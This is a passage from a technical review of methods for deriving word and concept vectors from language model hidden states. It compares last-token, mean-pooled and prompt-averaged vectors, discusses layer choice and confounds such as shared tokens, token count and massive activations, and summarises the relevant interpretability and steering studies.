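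Last-token vectors can also be used to create unembedding rows for multi-token words, which have no rows of their own. Kaplan and colleagues used single-token words to fit a linear map from hidden states to unembedding rows, applied it to the last-token vectors of multi-token words, and refined the results with a short training run. The model could then predict those words as single tokens, and did so more often than when each word's row was the average of its tokens' rows.

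### What later work confirms and disputes

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, artificially split words in twelve models from eight families and compared the hidden state at the last piece with that of the intact word, near the end of the model. In Llama-2-7b, the most similar fifth of splits led to the same top prediction as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the least similar fifth.

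One experiment tested how the model assembles words by copying the output of single components from one run into another. The two words in each pair shared a last token, as in "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". The model reconstructs "poor" well from its pieces (similarity 0.91) but "error" badly (0.48). The experiment replaced the output of one early attention layer at the "or" of "error" with its output at the "or" of "poor". Across thousands of such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between a failed run and a successful reconstruction of the first word. The same intervention had about an eighth of the effect on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The model therefore does more at the last piece of a word than the usual mixing of neighbouring tokens. It also assembles words of up to six pieces at the last piece, with the middle pieces passing information along.

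Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as retrieving a stored word, while Busigin and Pinter describe it as computing the word from its parts. Busigin and Pinter scaled a feed-forward output up from zero to its normal size and found that reconstruction improved smoothly, which they say rules out a discrete lookup. This isn't conclusive, because scaling the result of a lookup could also produce a smooth curve. Kaplan and colleagues also call their lexicon "soft" and say that it combines several vectors, so the positions are closer than they seem. The dispute matters for unfamiliar words, because a model that can only retrieve should fail on a word it has not stored, while one that composes might partly represent it.

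All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence for newer models in *Defragmenting Language Models*. They applied the Patchscopes test to Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models to add words to the models' vocabularies, and found that the models assemble words in stages. For example, the name "Layla" has the tokens "L", "ay" and "la". "Lay" is readable at the second token after the first layer, and "Layla" is readable at the third token by the fifth layer. An earlier token can therefore hold a usable vector for the wrong word, as "cat" might in "caterpillar".

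Mehta and colleagues found the vectors less useful in those of their 14 languages the model doesn't officially support. Finetuning can also change how well a model assembles words. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that it improved assembly in Arabic and German but made it worse in Chinese. Good results for English words in a base model therefore don't guarantee good vectors in another language or in a finetuned version.

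### Choosing the layer

At the input to the first layer, the vector for "Athens" is simply the lookup-table entry for "ens". Near the end, the hidden state increasingly represents the model's prediction of the next token. The useful layers lie in between, but the studies above put the best one in different places, even within Llama-2-7b:

| Test | Layer |
|---|---|
| Remaining layers can largely reconstruct a word split in two | 2 |
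| The same for a word split into six | 6 |
| Model can repeat a multi-token word from its vector | 5–7 |
| Vectors best separate words from nonwords | 13 |
| Split word is closest to the intact word's input entry | 15 |

These results are compatible because the tests set different requirements. In the first two rows, Busigin and Pinter leave the vector in its usual layer, so the remaining layers can finish processing it. The repetition test moves the vector to the input of a new prompt, where a state from a late layer may be hard to use even if it represents the word well. The last test requires the vector to resemble an input entry, but a vector can represent a word well without resembling one.

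For comparing words, it makes sense to choose a layer after the model has combined the tokens of the longest words in the sample, but before the activation mainly reflects next-token prediction. In Llama-2-7b, about layers 6 to 20 are a reasonable range because the separation between words and nonwords is stable there. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which predicts word vectors from brain recordings, uses layer 20 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. It avoids the final layer on the assumption that that layer more strongly reflects the expected next token.

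At later layers in the range, the activation contains more information about the surrounding text. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe to recognise successful assembly in isolated words, then applied it to words in Wikipedia sentences. The probe transferred well at the layer where assembly is largely complete, but worse in deeper layers, as context accumulated. So an earlier layer is better for a vector of the word on its own, and a later one for its meaning in a particular sentence.

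Layer numbers don't carry over between models. Busigin and Pinter found that assembly depends on how a model encodes token positions. Llama-2-7b uses rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and largely assembles a four-piece word by layer 5. GPT2-XL, which learns a separate vector for each position, takes until layer 17. Studies also number layers differently. The input vectors are layer 0 in the EEG study and layer −1 in the erasure study, so "layer 1" can mean the output of the first layer or the second.

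### Words that share a last token

The most obvious danger is that the vector represents the last token rather than the whole word. "Star Wars" and "Napoleonic Wars" have identical vectors at the input because they end in the same token, and any similarity that survives in later layers could be mistaken for similarity in meaning.

Sometimes the model fails to join the pieces even when they are easy to recognise. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" + "vanced", Llama-2-7b predicted much the same continuations as after the intact word. When they split it into "advance" + "d", its predictions included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The tokenizer doesn't normally split the word in either of these ways, so the example doesn't show how common such failures are.

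Erasure may not remove the problem by the middle layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that linear probes identify the input token easily in the earliest layers, less well at mid-depth, and better again later, before a final decline. In its tests, surface wording most often misleads the model in the middle layers, where the probes do worst. A token can therefore still influence the vector after a linear probe has stopped detecting it.

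To test whether spelling affects the vectors, one can compare three groups of word pairs at the chosen layer: unrelated words that share a last token, unrelated words that share no token, and related words that share no token. Spelling has an effect if pairs in the first group are more similar than pairs in the second. A good vector for "Star Wars" should be closer to "Jurassic Park" than to "Napoleonic Wars". As with unembedding rows, subtracting the average vector of all the words before comparing helps, and *From Associations to Activations* (2026) does this.

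The check is especially important for categories. English compound names usually end in the more general noun, so "polar bear" and "brown bear" share both a category and a last token. Their vectors might cluster because the model represents bears as a kind of animal, or only because both names end in "bear". Names such as "sea lion" and "guinea pig" can separate the two explanations because their last word names a different animal.

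### Spaces, punctuation and bare words

Many scripts take the final token of the prompt, which may not belong to the word. *Where meaning lives* (2026), for example, places words in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", which ends in a question mark. The EEG study avoids this problem by stripping punctuation before locating a word's last token.

A space or punctuation mark after the word may also hold useful information about it. Nguyen and Leng got working vectors from the space after a word, and some of the sequences that score highly for erasure end in a comma, such as "flat ninths,". But none of these studies compares this position with the word's last token, so it is unclear how much information moves to the later position. A researcher who wants to use the later position should test both on the same words.

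Causal attention makes it possible to check exactly whether the code is reading the right position. Adding a comma after "Athens" can't change the hidden state at its last token, "ens", as long as the word's own tokens stay the same. If the vector changes by more than a rounding error, the code is reading the wrong token.

For the same reason, any context meant to settle a word's sense has to come before it. A later mention of Brazil can't affect the vector for "real". Adding a prefix can help, as it did with the currency names, but in Feucht and colleagues' analogy tests, accuracy for common capitals and nationality adjectives was slightly better without one. One can find ambiguous words by running each word with and without the prefix and checking whether its nearest neighbours change.

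### Words the model may never assemble

Every word has a last token, so the procedure returns a vector even for a rare word that the model hasn't learned. The vector itself doesn't show whether the model has learned the word. Kaplan and colleagues found that many of the real words their classifier mistook for nonwords were rare and complex, such as "Unitarianism". The erasure study covers only names that the model has learned, so it doesn't show what happens with fictional towns or people who aren't famous.

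The repetition prompt is a practical check, since it works for any word and needs no training. Success is good evidence that the vector identifies the word, though not that the model represents the word's meaning. Failure is harder to interpret, because the vector may represent the word in a form that the model can't use at its input.

Busigin and Pinter offer a faster alternative. They average the early-layer vectors of well-assembled words and of badly assembled words separately, and use the difference between the two averages as a probe. In Llama-2-7b, the probe ranks a well-assembled word above a badly assembled one 94% of the time when the words are in isolation and 97% of the time in natural text. But they left out the middle 60% of cases, which are the hardest to classify, and used only words that also exist as single tokens. They leave open whether the same mechanism governs words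 that are always split.

Dropping every word that fails a check would bring back some of the skew toward common words that the last-token method was supposed to avoid. It is better to report how many words fail and run the analysis with and without them.

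## Averaging over all the tokens of a word

If a model doesn't fully assemble a rare word at its last token, the earlier tokens may hold information that the last-token vector lacks. Mean pooling is meant to keep that information by averaging the hidden states of all the word's tokens at one layer. For "Athens" in Llama-2-7b, the result is the midpoint of the hidden states at "Ath" and "ens". For a single-token word, mean pooling and the last-token method give the same vector.

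An average of unembedding rows is the same for "admit" and *mitad*, which have the same tokens in a different order, but an average of hidden states can differ, because after the first layer each hidden state depends on the tokens before it. At the input to the first layer, which many studies call layer 0, token order still has no effect on the average. "The mean over the word's tokens" can refer to an average of either unembedding rows or hidden states, and the two give quite different results.

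### A toy case

Whether averaging helps depends on which of the word's tokens contain information about the concept. Suppose each token's hidden state has a component of length 1 that is specific to that token and orthogonal to both the concept direction and the other tokens' specific components. Some tokens also have a component of length 2 along the concept direction. A good vector for the word should have a cosine similarity close to 1 with the concept direction.

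If only the last of the word's T tokens has the concept component, the hidden states add up to T pieces of length 1 and one piece of length 2, all at right angles. The cosine between the mean and the concept is then

2 / √(4 + T)

If every token has the concept component, these components add up along a single direction, while the tokens' own pieces partly average out. The cosine becomes

2 / √(4 + 1/T)

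The last-token vector gives 2/√5 in both cases, however long the word is.

| Tokens in the word | Last-token vector | Mean, concept at last token only | Mean, concept at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

Real words will often fall between these extremes. If k of the T tokens have the concept component, including the last one, the cosine is 2k/√(4k² + T). This is higher than the last-token value exactly when k is greater than √T, however strong the concept component is. For the mean to do better, both tokens of a two-token word would need the component, but only 21 tokens of a 400-token passage would. Mean pooling can therefore work well for passages and badly for words in the same model.

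With causal attention, many names, such as "Space Needle", should be close to the case where only the last token has the concept component. But real hidden states aren't orthogonal, because they usually share a large common component. Averaging over tokens doesn't remove that component, so subtracting the average vector of all the words is still worthwhile.

### Earlier work on encoder models

Researchers first compared these methods in encoder models, where every token can draw on the whole sentence, including later tokens. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, tested nine ways of combining a word's tokens in two multilingual encoders and nine languages. The choice of method mattered most for grammar and made little difference for recognising names. When a small classifier identified the case of a Finnish noun from the hidden states of one encoder, mBERT,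 its accuracy was 33.0% with the first token, 88.1% with the mean, 90.7% with the last token and 93.9% with a weighted average whose weights were learned. The last token presumably did much better than the first because Finnish marks case at the end of the word. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) also found that the last token did better than the mean on grammatical tasks, by six to seven percentage points. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three methods, because a conclusion drawn from only one may not hold for the others.

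### Rebuilding a name from one vector

For models with causal attention, the most direct comparison on words and names comes from *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025), which tested how well a model can write out a name given only one vector for it. The researchers took the vector from a sentence containing the name, inserted it at the model's input, and added a second vector trained to prompt the model to write the name. They counted a result as correct only if it matched the name exactly.

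Phi-2, a 32-layer Microsoft model, reproduced up to 64% of names from last-token vectors in its middle layers. When Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences, it reproduced at most 9%. The model therefore processes names differently from other strings of tokens, which fits the evidence that it combines a name's tokens into a unit.

They then replaced the last-token vector at each layer with the average of the hidden states at all the name's tokens. At layer 0, this is the average of the tokens' input vectors, and the model reproduced 51% of names from it, compared with 33% from the last token's input vector alone. Since this average contains no information about order, the model sometimes put the tokens in the wrong order, writing "YALIT" for "ITALY".

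The 64% is for a last-token vector that many layers have processed, while the 51% is for an average of input vectors that no layer has processed, so the two figures don't show that the last token is better than the mean. They do show that a last-token vector in the middle layers contains more than a mixture of the name's tokens. When Morand and colleagues compared last-token vectors with averages of hidden states from the same layer, the averages were better overall for reproducing names.

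But this test favors vectors that preserve information about a word's form. One failure in the random sample is "Rangoon", for which the model wrote "Yangon", another name for the same city, so the vector may have represented the right entity. The mean also has a built-in advantage because it includes the hidden states at "Mand", "el" and "bro", which still identify pieces of "Mandelbrot". The work on token erasure found that such pieces become hard to read at the last token.

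A second experiment tested meaning more directly. Morand and colleagues trained a linear map on 50 examples to turn the vector for a landmark into the vector for its country, for example from "Eiffel Tower" to "France", and then had the model write out the result. With last-token vectors, the map produced the right country for 74% of the test landmarks. Averaging over the tokens made the results worse. A linear "cleaning" step also made them worse, although it had improved the reproduction of names.

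The difference may arise because, as the toy case suggests, a name's spelling is spread over all its tokens, while the model's knowledge about the named thing is mostly at the last one. If so, the mean represents the name better, and the last-token vector represents the entity better. This is the best reason so far to prefer last-token vectors for concepts, but the evidence comes from one small model released in 2023. The linear map also has over six million weights fitted to only 50 examples, so part of the difference could come from how easily the map fits each kind of vector.

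### Adding the pieces of a split word

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested whether the vectors of a word's pieces add up to the vector of the whole word in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*. The pieces' sum points in the same direction as their mean, so the results also apply to mean pooling when a study compares only angles.

They used 3,432 English words that are single tokens in all six models they tested but can also be split into two tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". They ran the pieces through the model separately and added the two vectors. Using 2,745 of the words, they found the rotation of the whole space that best aligned the sums with the vectors of the intact words. For the remaining 687, they checked whether the intact word nearest each rotated sum was the right one.

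Adding the vectors worked better than multiplying them or taking their absolute difference, but how well it worked depended on the model. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sums matched the intact words well even in the later layers. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, they matched well in the early layers and less well towards the end. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the match was moderate at the input and disappeared almost immediately. Words built from meaningful parts, such as "hotpot", matched better than roots such as "dog".

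When Peng and colleagues fed both pieces to the model together, so that the second could draw on the first, the match improved in every model. The Llama models showed a close match in their middle layers. However, the sum in this experiment includes the last-token vector, which may represent the whole word by those layers, so the improvement could come mostly or entirely from that vector.

Because the comparison allows a rotation, a match shows that the sums are arranged relative to each other much as the vectors of the intact words are, but not that each sum points in the same direction as its own word's vector. A study that uses means for multi-token words and ordinary hidden states for single-token words may therefore be comparing misaligned vectors, even if each set is well organised on its own.

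### Evidence from passages and generated text

Larger comparisons of pooling methods have mostly used whole passages. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 methods on 17 concepts, such as academic tone, hedging and toxicity, in three models. Most of its passages are 300 to 500 tokens long, so the results are only indirect evidence about words.

Each method turned a passage into one vector, which a linear probe then used to separate passages with the concept from those without it. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen passage with the concept above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

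| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical pooling (the best of the 19) | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Passage's last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Passage's first token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 |

The averages understate the differences between methods, because some concepts work well with almost any method and others work poorly with all of them. For concepts of medium difficulty, the best method beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. On average, the plain mean beat the last token only slightly, and in Llama the last token did better. The mean's weak result is surprising, because a quality such as academic tone should show up at far more than the 21 tokens that the toy case requires.

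Four of the hardest concepts scored about 0.4, which is worse than guessing. For these concepts, the passages without the concept are rewritten versions of the passages with it. If the probe trains on one version of a passage and is tested on the other, it may learn to give the wrong answer, because the two are nearly identical but have opposite labels. This would lower the scores of all the methods and may hide differences between them.

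Agarwal concludes that pooling matters much less than construction, the step that turns many passage vectors into a concept direction. Subtracting the average vector of passages without the concept from the average of those with it scored 0.15 higher than a method called RepE, while the best pooling method scored only 0.016 higher than using the last token. But the first figure compares the best construction method with the worst, and the second compares the best pooling method with a fairly good one. The best and worst pooling methods differ by 0.28, because the first token is useless, and the two best construction methods differ by only 0.006. A poor choice at either step can therefore lower the score a lot, but choosing among the better options makes little difference.

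Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, averaged over text the model had generated. They gave Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images, asked it to imagine each scene, and averaged the final-layer hidden states over the first 128 tokens of its answer. They used a separate vision model to measure how similar the images were, then checked whether captions with similar vectors belonged to similar images. Their measure of agreement is 1 when the two patterns of similarity are identical.

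The mean over the generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than the score for any single generated token and much higher than the 0.184 for the mean over the prompt's tokens. The gap between the two means may be smaller when each method uses its best layer, because prompt tokens work best in the intermediate layers. Wang and colleagues shuffled the captions and images to check whether averaging raises the score even when there is no real relationship between them, and the advantage of the mean disappeared.

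The result for the prompt's tokens is more relevant to words, because a word given to a model is part of the prompt. Averaging over all the prompt's tokens did no better than taking one of the later ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to causal attention, under which the earlier tokens may only dilute the average. The same should apply within a word, although they didn't test single words.

A researcher could also adapt Wang and colleagues' method to get a concept vector, by asking the model to describe "northeastern" and averaging over the description. Most of the vector would then come from tokens after the complete word. But any mistakes in the description would become part of the vector. When Wang and colleagues used a weaker model, OLMo3-7B-Think, it wrote that Dublin's Poolbeg Generating Station was near Toronto.

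### The first token's unusual length

In many models, a few tokens have hidden states far longer than the rest, because a few of the entries in these vectors are larger than normal, often by several orders of magnitude. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) study these massive activations in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* and find that they persist through most of the network. In Llama-2-7b, they appear in layer 2 and disappear in layer 31 of 32. In Qwen3 8B, they last from layer 7 to the final two of 36. These ranges include nearly all the layers from which a researcher would want to take a concept vector.

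*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) links the large values to the first position in the text. If a script feeds the model a word by itself with no start marker, the word's first token is in that position. Suppose that token's hidden state has length 100 and the hidden states of the word's other three tokens have length 1. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations make hidden states nearly constant, so the long vector will point in almost the same direction for every word. After mean pooling, the vectors for two unrelated four-token words would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9997.

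The last-token method avoids this problem for multi-token words but not for single-token words, whose last token is also their first. In a list that mixes the two, all the single-token words could look nearly identical, and a researcher might mistake them for a tight cluster of related concepts.

Each attention or feed-forward step in the model first rescales the hidden state to a standard length, so one very long vector doesn't dominate the others as it does in a plain average. A researcher can get a similar effect by scaling every hidden state to length 1 before averaging. But the first token's vector would still make up a quarter of a four-token average, even though it contains almost no information about the word.

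You can check for the problem by printing the length of the hidden state at every token of every word, at the chosen layer, and looking for outliers. Putting a start marker or a short neutral phrase before the word, and leaving it out of the average, should solve most cases. The word's own tokens are still worth checking, because massive activations can also occur after the first position. The check is also necessary for newer models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that one new attention design halved the largest hidden values and another reduced them by 60%. A value hundreds of times too large would still be a serious problem after either reduction.

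### Early tokens and shared beginnings

Because attention is causal, "Space Needle" and "Space Jam" have identical hidden states at "Space" after the same context, and mean pooling includes this state in both vectors. If two four-token words share their first three tokens, and their five distinct hidden states have the same length and are at right angles to each other, their means have a cosine similarity of 0.75 even if the words are unrelated.

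Mean pooling therefore gives a shared ending less weight than the last-token method does, but it also lets a shared beginning make the vectors of unrelated words similar. Scientific and technical terms often begin alike, and so do many place names ("New York", "New Delhi"). A researcher can check for this by repeating the earlier three-group comparison with unrelated words that share a first token instead of a last one.

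Another check is to leave out the first token of each multi-token word and recompute the averages. If a finding no longer holds, it depended on hidden states that the model computed before it had processed the whole word. If it still holds, it could depend on the middle tokens, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with the last token alone.

One possible remedy is to write the word twice and average only over the tokens of the second copy. Each of these tokens can draw on the complete first copy, so none represents only a fragment of the word. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Springer and colleagues that repeating a prompt improves embeddings (vectors that summarise a text). Repeating a single word might create a new problem, because the model can predict the rest of the second copy from the first. The later layers would then partly reflect this copying, so a middle layer is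 probably safer.

### Token count as a confound

In the toy case, the mean's cosine with the concept changes with the number of tokens, even though the strength of the concept component stays the same. The number of tokens also changes the cosine between two words that share the concept but no tokens. If each word has one token, the cosine is 0.80. If each has four, it is 0.50 when only the last token has the concept component and 0.94 when every token does.

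A researcher who compares common animals with rare ones could therefore find that one group is more tightly clustered only because its names have fewer or more tokens. The effect could go in either direction, so you can't predict from the token counts alone which group will look tighter.

Averaging also changes dot products. If only the last token has the concept component, the mean's projection onto the concept direction is 2/T, which falls from 2 for a single-token word to 0.5 for a four-token word. A probe with a fixed threshold, trained mostly on short words, could reject long words that represent the concept just as strongly. Scaling the vectors to the same length reduces this effect but doesn't remove the differences in cosine.

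Token count is also related to a word's frequency and its length in letters. Longer names tend to be rarer, and Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency in a large text collection mattered more than its number of tokens for whether the model could reproduce it. An apparent effect of token count may therefore be an effect of familiarity. Switching to last-token vectors removes the effect of averaging but not of familiarity. Peng and colleagues found that in some models, the summed vectors of a word's pieces preserve its length in letters, so a probe might separate two categories by word length.

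The simplest check is to train a classifier to predict the category from the token count alone. If it does better than chance, a probe trained on the vectors may be relying on token count too. The researcher should then repeat the analysis on words with equal token counts and, if possible, similar frequencies. Agarwal limits the difference between paired passages to 25 tokens so that methods can't exploit length, but words need an exact match, since one extra token can double a word's length.

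If there are too few words for exact matching, random strings can serve as a control. Each string has the same number of tokens as one of the real words and takes that word's category, and the analysis is rerun on the strings. The strings have no shared meaning, so if their categories still separate, token count is probably responsible. This control can't detect an effect of frequency, because nearly all the random strings will be rare or absent in the model's training data.

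## Averaging over prompts and contexts

A vector taken from one prompt reflects that prompt as well as the word in it, whether the researcher uses the vector at the last token or the mean over the word's tokens. Averaging over prompts lets the differences between them cancel out, but anything they have in common stays in the average, and removing it takes a second step.

### The procedure

The researcher first chooses prompts, which can be templates with a slot for the word, such as "She was reading about [word]", or natural sentences from a corpus. Templates give every concept the same context, while corpus sentences show how people use the word but vary the context from one word to the next. The researcher then extracts one vector from each prompt, at the same layer and position, and averages them. Finally, the researcher subtracts a baseline, which is the average vector of many other concepts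 extracted in the same way.

With causal attention, the vector at a word depends only on that word and the text before it, so a hundred corpus sentences that open with the word all produce the same vector. Reading the vector at the prompt's final token avoids this, but the vector there also contains more information about the template.

### Concept, template and noise

It helps to write the vector of concept c in prompt j as a sum of three parts:

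vⱼ(c) = u(c) + sⱼ + eⱼ(c)

The concept part u(c) is the same in every prompt, and the template part sⱼ is the same for every concept placed in prompt j. The noise eⱼ(c) is whatever depends on the particular combination of concept and prompt. For example, after "You will have to pay in", the vector for "real" should move towards the currency meaning, while the vector for "yen" should move less. The same prompt always gives the same hidden state, so running it again doesn't reduce this noise.

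Averaging over k prompts gives

v̄(c) = u(c) + s̄ + ē(c)

If the noise is independent between prompts, averaging over k prompts shrinks it by a factor of √k, so 25 prompts reduce it to a fifth and 100 to a tenth. Features that vary between templates also partly average out. But if all the templates are English questions, adding more of them won't remove the features they share, such as being in English or being a question.

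Suppose the vectors for "justice" and "bicycles" have concept parts of length 1 at right angles to each other, and share a template part of length 3 at right angles to both. Ignoring noise, the dot product of the two vectors is 3² = 9 and each has a squared length of 1 + 9 = 10, so their cosine is 0.9. This similarity comes entirely from the template, but a researcher might take it as evidence that the model represents justice and bicycles as closely related.

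### Subtracting a baseline

The average vector of N concepts in the same prompts is ū + s̄, again ignoring noise. Subtracting it from a concept's vector leaves u(c) − ū, and the template part is gone. If the N concept parts all have length 1 and are at right angles, any two of the new vectors have a dot product of −1/N and a squared length of 1 − 1/N. Their cosine is

(−1/N) / (1 − 1/N) = −1/(N − 1)

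For 100 concepts, this cosine is about −0.01, close to the true value of zero. For five concepts it is −0.25, and for two it is −1 regardless of the vectors. A small baseline can therefore make unrelated concepts look like opposites. If the baseline consists of N other concepts, the cosine is instead 1/(N + 1), or about +0.01 when N is 100.

Subtraction also removes anything else the baseline concepts share. Suppose every animal's vector has an "animal" component of length 2 and a component of its own of length 1, with all components at right angles. The vectors for any two animals then have a cosine of 0.8. If the baseline is the mean of 100 animals, including these two, the cosine drops to −0.01 because the subtraction removes the animal component. If only a tenth of the baseline words are animals, nine-tenths of that component remains. A study should therefore list its baseline words,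 since the similarities it reports depend on them.

The additive formula is a simplification. If a template affects different concepts differently, subtracting a baseline removes only its average effect. The remainder counts as noise, and only averaging over different templates reduces it.

### One prompt and a baseline

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) subtracted a baseline but used only one prompt per word. He was studying whether Claude models can detect a concept that someone has added to their hidden states. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and recorded the hidden state at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. To get vectors for 50 words, such as "dust" and "secrecy", he subtracted the mean hidden state over 100 other words, such as "desks" and "laughter".

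When added strongly enough, the vectors made the models' answers involve the word. In one test, Lindsey added the vector for an unrelated word such as "bread" while the model read a sentence. All the models he tested performed well above chance at both naming the word and repeating the sentence. Detecting an added concept before being influenced by it was harder, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) also computes vectors for concrete nouns against a large set of baseline words.

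Such a vector may not represent only the word. As Lindsey points out, the model is about to talk about the word when it reaches the colon. Subtracting the baseline should remove any general preparation to explain something, but a plan for explaining dust in particular would remain, and a single prompt can't separate that plan from the concept. The baseline also consists of nouns, mostly plural. Lindsey made vectors for verbs and famous people too. If he used the same baseline for them, those vectors would keep whatever distinguishes verbs or names from common nouns.

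The negative of such a vector has no obvious meaning either. Unlike the male-to-female direction, which reverses to female-to-male, "dust minus the average word" doesn't reverse to the opposite of dust. When Lindsey added negative vectors, the models sometimes reported noticing something, but the words they named followed no discernible pattern.

The choice of token matters even among tokens that are the same in every prompt. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested four tokens at the end of the prompt on 512 concepts, such as moods and fears, in Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the token, the resulting vectors steered between 26.6% and 61.3% of the concepts, and the token used in earlier work steered 49.3%. The best fixed token also differed between kinds of concept, and one steered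 99% of moods but only about 10% of fears. Their method compares prompts with and without an opening instruction that evokes the concept, and at each layer it picks the token that attends most to that instruction. This raised success to 78.2%, and further changes to how they trained the vectors raised it to about 95%. A failure with one token is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a direction for the concept, though success at steering doesn't guarantee that similarities between the vectors are meaningful.

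### Vectors that follow the format

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested how much of a vector comes from the format of the prompt, using seven relations between words, such as antonym, synonym, cause and effect, and singular and plural. Each prompt gave a few example pairs for a relation ("hot" and "cold", "big" and "small"), then a new word for the model to match. The questions were open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, or multiple-choice in English, with 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

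Their vectors are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads at the prompt's final token. They chose the heads in two ways:

- For a *function vector*, they broke the pattern in a prompt by pairing the answers with unrelated words. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and kept the heads that most increased the probability of the right answer.
- For a *Concept Vector*, a narrower use of the term than usual, they computed the cosine between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They kept the heads whose outputs were most similar when two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format.

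The function vectors clustered by format. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, while those for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The Concept Vectors clustered mainly by relation, though a weaker format cluster remained, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.55. The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, with no overlap among the top five in any of the models.

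The steering results show what remains in a vector after averaging within one format. For each relation and format, Opiełka and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over the 50 prompts and added the result to a new prompt, which mixed English antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of *salé*, the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token's probability rose most with each antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

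| Format of the 50 prompts | Function vector | Concept Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su", as in *sucré* (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model start a multiple-choice answer. Averaging over fifty prompts didn't remove the format, and the decomposition above implies that averaging over five thousand wouldn't either.

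Opiełka and colleagues also argue that a function vector contains no format-independent linear representation of the relation, because a shared representation should show up in the cosine. This doesn't follow if the format part is large. If it is three times as long as the concept part, as in the earlier example, different concepts in one format have a cosine of 0.9, while the same concept in two formats has a cosine of only 0.1 if the format parts are at right angles. The reported similarities look much like this. Subtracting each format's average over the seven relations would show whether a common part remains, but the reported cosines are between raw outputs.

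Another of their experiments suggests that multiple-choice and open-ended prompts share something useful. Copying a single head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into broken open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23. Copying in the opposite direction raised it by only 0.02.

An earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found that Concept Vectors for the same relation had a mean similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. With one worked example in the prompt, the vectors clustered by surface form, and clusters by relation appeared with two or more. The study found no format-independent vector for "previous" and "next". Prompts for these concepts clustered by whether they used words or letters, or by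 familiar lists such as the days of the week.

Both studies concern relations rather than words, and both take the vector from the position where the model is preparing an answer, so the format probably matters more there than at a word's own last token. But the remedy for words is also to average over several formats and subtract a separate baseline for each format.

### Static vectors from contextual ones

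Averaging over contexts became common as a way to use older tools on newer models. Researchers had developed many methods for analysing the fixed (static) vectors of word2vec, but models such as BERT, an encoder from 2018, give a word a different vector in every sentence. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) compared two ways of getting one vector per word: feeding the model the word by itself, and averaging the word's vectors over sentences that contain it.

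They tested the resulting vectors on word pairs that people had rated for similarity or relatedness, measuring the rank correlation between those ratings and the vectors' cosines. Averaging over sentences did substantially better than using the word alone, and the plain mean did better than taking the largest or smallest value of each coordinate. For words of several tokens, the mean over the tokens also beat the last token, even in GPT-2, which uses causal attention. However, most of the test words are common, so only a few are likely to have several tokens.

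The scores also rose with the number of sentences. These scores are for the 12-layer BERT, using the best layer for each test. The second column is the total divided by 2,005, the number of test words.

| Sentences in total | Average per word | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.457 | 0.304 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.698 | 0.702 | 0.501 | 0.349 |
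| 500,000 | 250 | 0.726 | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.385 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.724 | 0.705 | 0.513 | 0.395 |

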